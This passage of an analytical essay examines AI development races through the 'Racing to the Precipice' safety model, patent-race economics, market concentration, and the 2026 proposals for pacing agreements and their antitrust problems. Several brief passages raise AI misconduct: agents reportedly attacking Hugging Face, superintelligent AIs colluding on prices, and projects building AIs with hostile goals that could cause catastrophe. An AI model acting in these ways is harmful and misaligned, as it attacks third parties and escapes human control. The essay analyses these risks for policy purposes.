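A shortage of chips could cancel much of this. If all the sellers together could serve only half the factories, the factories would bid against one another, and the price could approach €100 million even with five sellers. The price could also rise that high if superintelligent AIs coordinated instead of undercutting each other, as Kokotajlo suspects they would.

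How the gains are divided also affects who owns the economy later. A single seller that made €90 million a year from each factory could soon afford to buy the factories. Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually buy most of the world's physical capital this way. If the German owners keep the money instead, they can build the next generation of robots themselves.

### Racing to the precipice

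Competition looks less attractive when safety is considered. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

There are *n* teams, and the first to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

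A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

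They solve the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

*s = μ / (e·n)*

or 1 if that is smaller. Reducing safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *s·e*. The cost is an extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at the safety level in the formula.

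If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c/(e·n − e + 1)*, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team always wins, and its safety level is *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-best team. If it were any more cautious, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it.

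The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *e* is 1.

| What teams know | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |

More teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to cut corners. Lower enmity (*e*) also reduces the danger. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and everyone's capability known,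 halving *e* reduces the risk from 67 to 45 percent.

When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), the earlier formula multiplied by *μ*, so the competitors that keep the leader from dominating also leave it less room to be careful. Leaks should have the same effect as extra competitors, although Armstrong and colleagues don't include them.

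The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that second place is worth nothing. It leaves out customers and governments, who may punish a careless developer before it wins. It also counts a safe AI as a complete success for its owner, even if the owner uses it to dominate everyone else. The model can show why a race might become more dangerous, but not whether that danger outweighs the protection that competitors give against a single ruler.

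Real developers do face competitive pressure. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. She cites a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition had not removed all of OpenAI's caution, since it paused its largest training run for several weeks in 2026 to improve its security.

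### When followers give up

Teams in the precipice model can't drop out, and they pay nothing to stay in. Firms in a real race have to keep paying for research, and a follower that expects to lose may drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when this happens.

Their simplest case has two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue alone, but both expect to lose money if neither drops out. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other gives up immediately.

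The reason is that the early firm will eventually have enough experience to break even against a rival that never quits, and from then on it won't leave. The late firm will not have reached that point yet, so it would expect a loss and have to stop. Both firms can foresee this, so the late firm can't frighten the early one into leaving, and anything it spends in the meantime is wasted. It therefore gives up, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's.

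Followers stay if they have some hope of taking the lead, which economists call leapfrogging. One way is through a race with stages. The firm that is behind may be lucky and make a preliminary invention first, which puts it ahead and may drive out the old leader. If both firms get past that stage, both may continue. Suppose the patent is worth *V*, research costs *c* a year, each firm has a constant rate of discovery *θ*, and the discount rate is *r*. A firm alone in the second stage expects a profit of

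*(θV − c) / (r + θ)*

and each of two firms expects

*(θV − c) / (r + 2θ)*

With a patent worth $100 million, costs of $10 million a year per firm, a discovery rate of 0.5 a year per firm and a discount rate of 10 percent, a single firm would expect a profit of about $67 million, while two competing firms would expect about $36 million each, so both would carry on.

The other way to leapfrog is to catch up before the leader notices. A follower can do this by working harder if firms learn only after a delay how hard their rivals are working and how far they have got. As the delay shrinks to zero, so does the lead needed to make the follower quit. Leaks about a follower's effort can therefore help the leader discourage it, even though leaks of methods help the follower.

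AI developers that come second still sell their models, so a small lead shouldn't drive them out. They have also overtaken the leader, as repeated changes at the top of the benchmark rankings show. Fudenberg and colleagues expect firms to compete vigorously when they are nearly level and can overtake each other, and expect followers to drop out once one firm gets far enough ahead.

An intelligence explosion could make the leader much harder to overtake, because a better AI would speed up every later stage of development. If investors believed this, and also that second place would earn nothing, they might stop funding followers while the gap was still small. The number of competitors would then fall just when competition was most needed to restrain the leader. A government that feared being second might fund a follower that investors had abandoned.

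### Many competitors and still one winner

If takeoff lasts a week, having many serious competitors gives little protection against monopoly, because a leader four months ahead would finish before any of its rivals began.

Mergers can reduce the number of competitors more gradually. Combining five equal developers into two would raise the average gap in the random example from 0.17 to 0.33 and leave employees with three fewer employers to choose from in the industry. Supply contracts and shared ownership could make firms dependent on one another without a formal merger.

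A leader might also leave its rivals in business but buy most of the chips, as in Davidson's scenario. Its better demonstrations would attract more investment, and its better algorithms would make each chip more productive. Suppose five companies each have 20 percent of the world's AI chips, and the leader can do three times as much research per chip as its rivals, so it can afford to outbid them. If it gets three-quarters of their chips, it has 80 percent and each rival has 5 percent. There are still five companies, but the leader has 16 times as many chips as each rival and can do 48 times as much research.

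This would work badly against a rival that owned its chips and understood what was happening. It would also attract the attention of competition authorities. Davidson expects the company to fight them in court, warn that breaking it up would damage the economy, and try to make the government depend on its services. Even a monopoly that survived for only a year might matter in a takeoff.

Governments can raise or lower the number of serious competitors. A government could lower it by giving one company public money, power stations and secret data, or by denying chips to the others. It could keep the number higher by funding a loss-making rival to a foreign company for years. The outcome depends on whether governments each back a different project or all back the same one, and on how many can afford to try.

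### One project or several

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage mergers. A merged project has no close rival, so it can delay a dangerous system without losing to somebody more reckless. It can also pool chips and safety research. In the model, with *μ* at 2, *e* at 1 and all teams' capabilities known to everyone, going from five teams to two reduces the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 percent.

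Merging teams reduces the risk less if it makes the remaining teams more hostile. Suppose five American developers and one Chinese developer, with enmity *e* at 0.5, became one national project in each country. The risk would fall from 50 to 23 percent if *e* stayed the same, but only to 42 percent if *e* rose to 1. National projects run by governments might well be more suspicious of each other than companies are.

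The main argument against merging is that whoever controls the only project would have no comparable rival. Customers would have no other seller, employees would have nowhere comparable to go, and no outside group could check the project's claims by building something similar. The project could also hoard its discoveries without the risk that a domestic rival would rediscover them. A single store of every company's secrets would be an unusually valuable target for spies.

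Adding projects can either raise or lower the risk from dangerous AI, so the argument is less one-sided than the race model suggests. Suppose each project independently has a 10 percent chance of building a powerful AI with hostile goals. With five projects, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one AI is hostile, but only a 0.001 percent chance that all five are. Having several projects is much safer than having one if the good AIs can contain a hostile one, but much more dangerous if a single hostile AI can cause a catastrophe. The independence assumption is optimistic, since the projects use similar methods and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

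A merger would also be hard to undo. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot one another's capabilities. A government that wanted careful development without permanent concentration might therefore prefer separate companies bound by common rules.

### Agreements to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if companies used it to work on safety. His proposal would not stop training or technical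 progress.

The proposal has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices as bank supervisors check banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

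*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the limits might look like. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking skill would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit how much computing power they use for training, or how they use AI to improve AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support. Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

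An agreement to slow down addresses the problem in the race model. If every company would rather go slowly together than race, but none will slow down first, a promise that others can check leaves all of them better off. Amodei's evaluators are there to do the checking. Halfway measures could be dangerous, though. In the model, reports that reveal how capable each company is without binding anyone to be careful would move the companies towards the public-information case, in which a close race is most reckless.

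A two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute adds cases in which an agreement fails. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes its four possible outcomes: both sides prefer to pause, both prefer to race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the follower races. The columnist thinks Amodei is assuming the last of these when he proposes to slow American progress while restricting China's access to chips. According to the article, the model's follower stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply does not change its mind.

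Checking the speed of research is also much harder than checking weapons. Satellites could count the missiles that American and Soviet arms agreements limited, but they can't show what a data centre is being used for. If a company allowed it, evaluators working inside could find out. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who understands a company's training methods could leak them.

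Critics of the proposal say it would create a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford the new rules while newcomers could not, and that limits on open models would remove a long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The objection could hold even if everyone involved is sincere about safety, because a rule that slows all companies equally preserves their order, and one with high fixed costs reduces their number.

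Under the Sherman Act, American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight think a promise to slow development could count as one. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" is a quote from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials doubt companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Existing guidance lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of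 development.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief had said it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The court has yet to decide whether that amounts to an illegal agreement.

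By November the proposal was more specific, though Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law with independent audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

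A fixed wait for each new AI generation slows an intelligence explosion proportionally more as development gets faster. If developing a generation takes 90 days, a 60-day wait makes the whole cycle 67 percent longer. If AI cuts development to 10 days, the same wait makes the cycle seven times as long. A 14-day wait would make the 90-day cycle 16 percent longer and the 10-day cycle 2.4 times as long.

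If every company obeyed, the wait would also bring followers closer in capability. A follower four months behind is about 12 generations behind if each generation takes 10 days, but fewer than two behind if each takes 70. Discoveries would also have more time to spread through leaks and job changes before the next generation. The rule could therefore make progress slower and more widely shared, unless the stronger security that Amodei also wants kept discoveries inside each company for longer.

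A follower outside the agreement would gain even more. If the leaders halved their speed, an outsider six months behind would catch up in a year by continuing at the leaders' old speed. It might slow down near the frontier, where it would have fewer discoveries to copy. Amodei's answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation. Those measures would help the leaders slow down without losing their lead, but they would also block some of the ways that followers now become or remain serious competitors.
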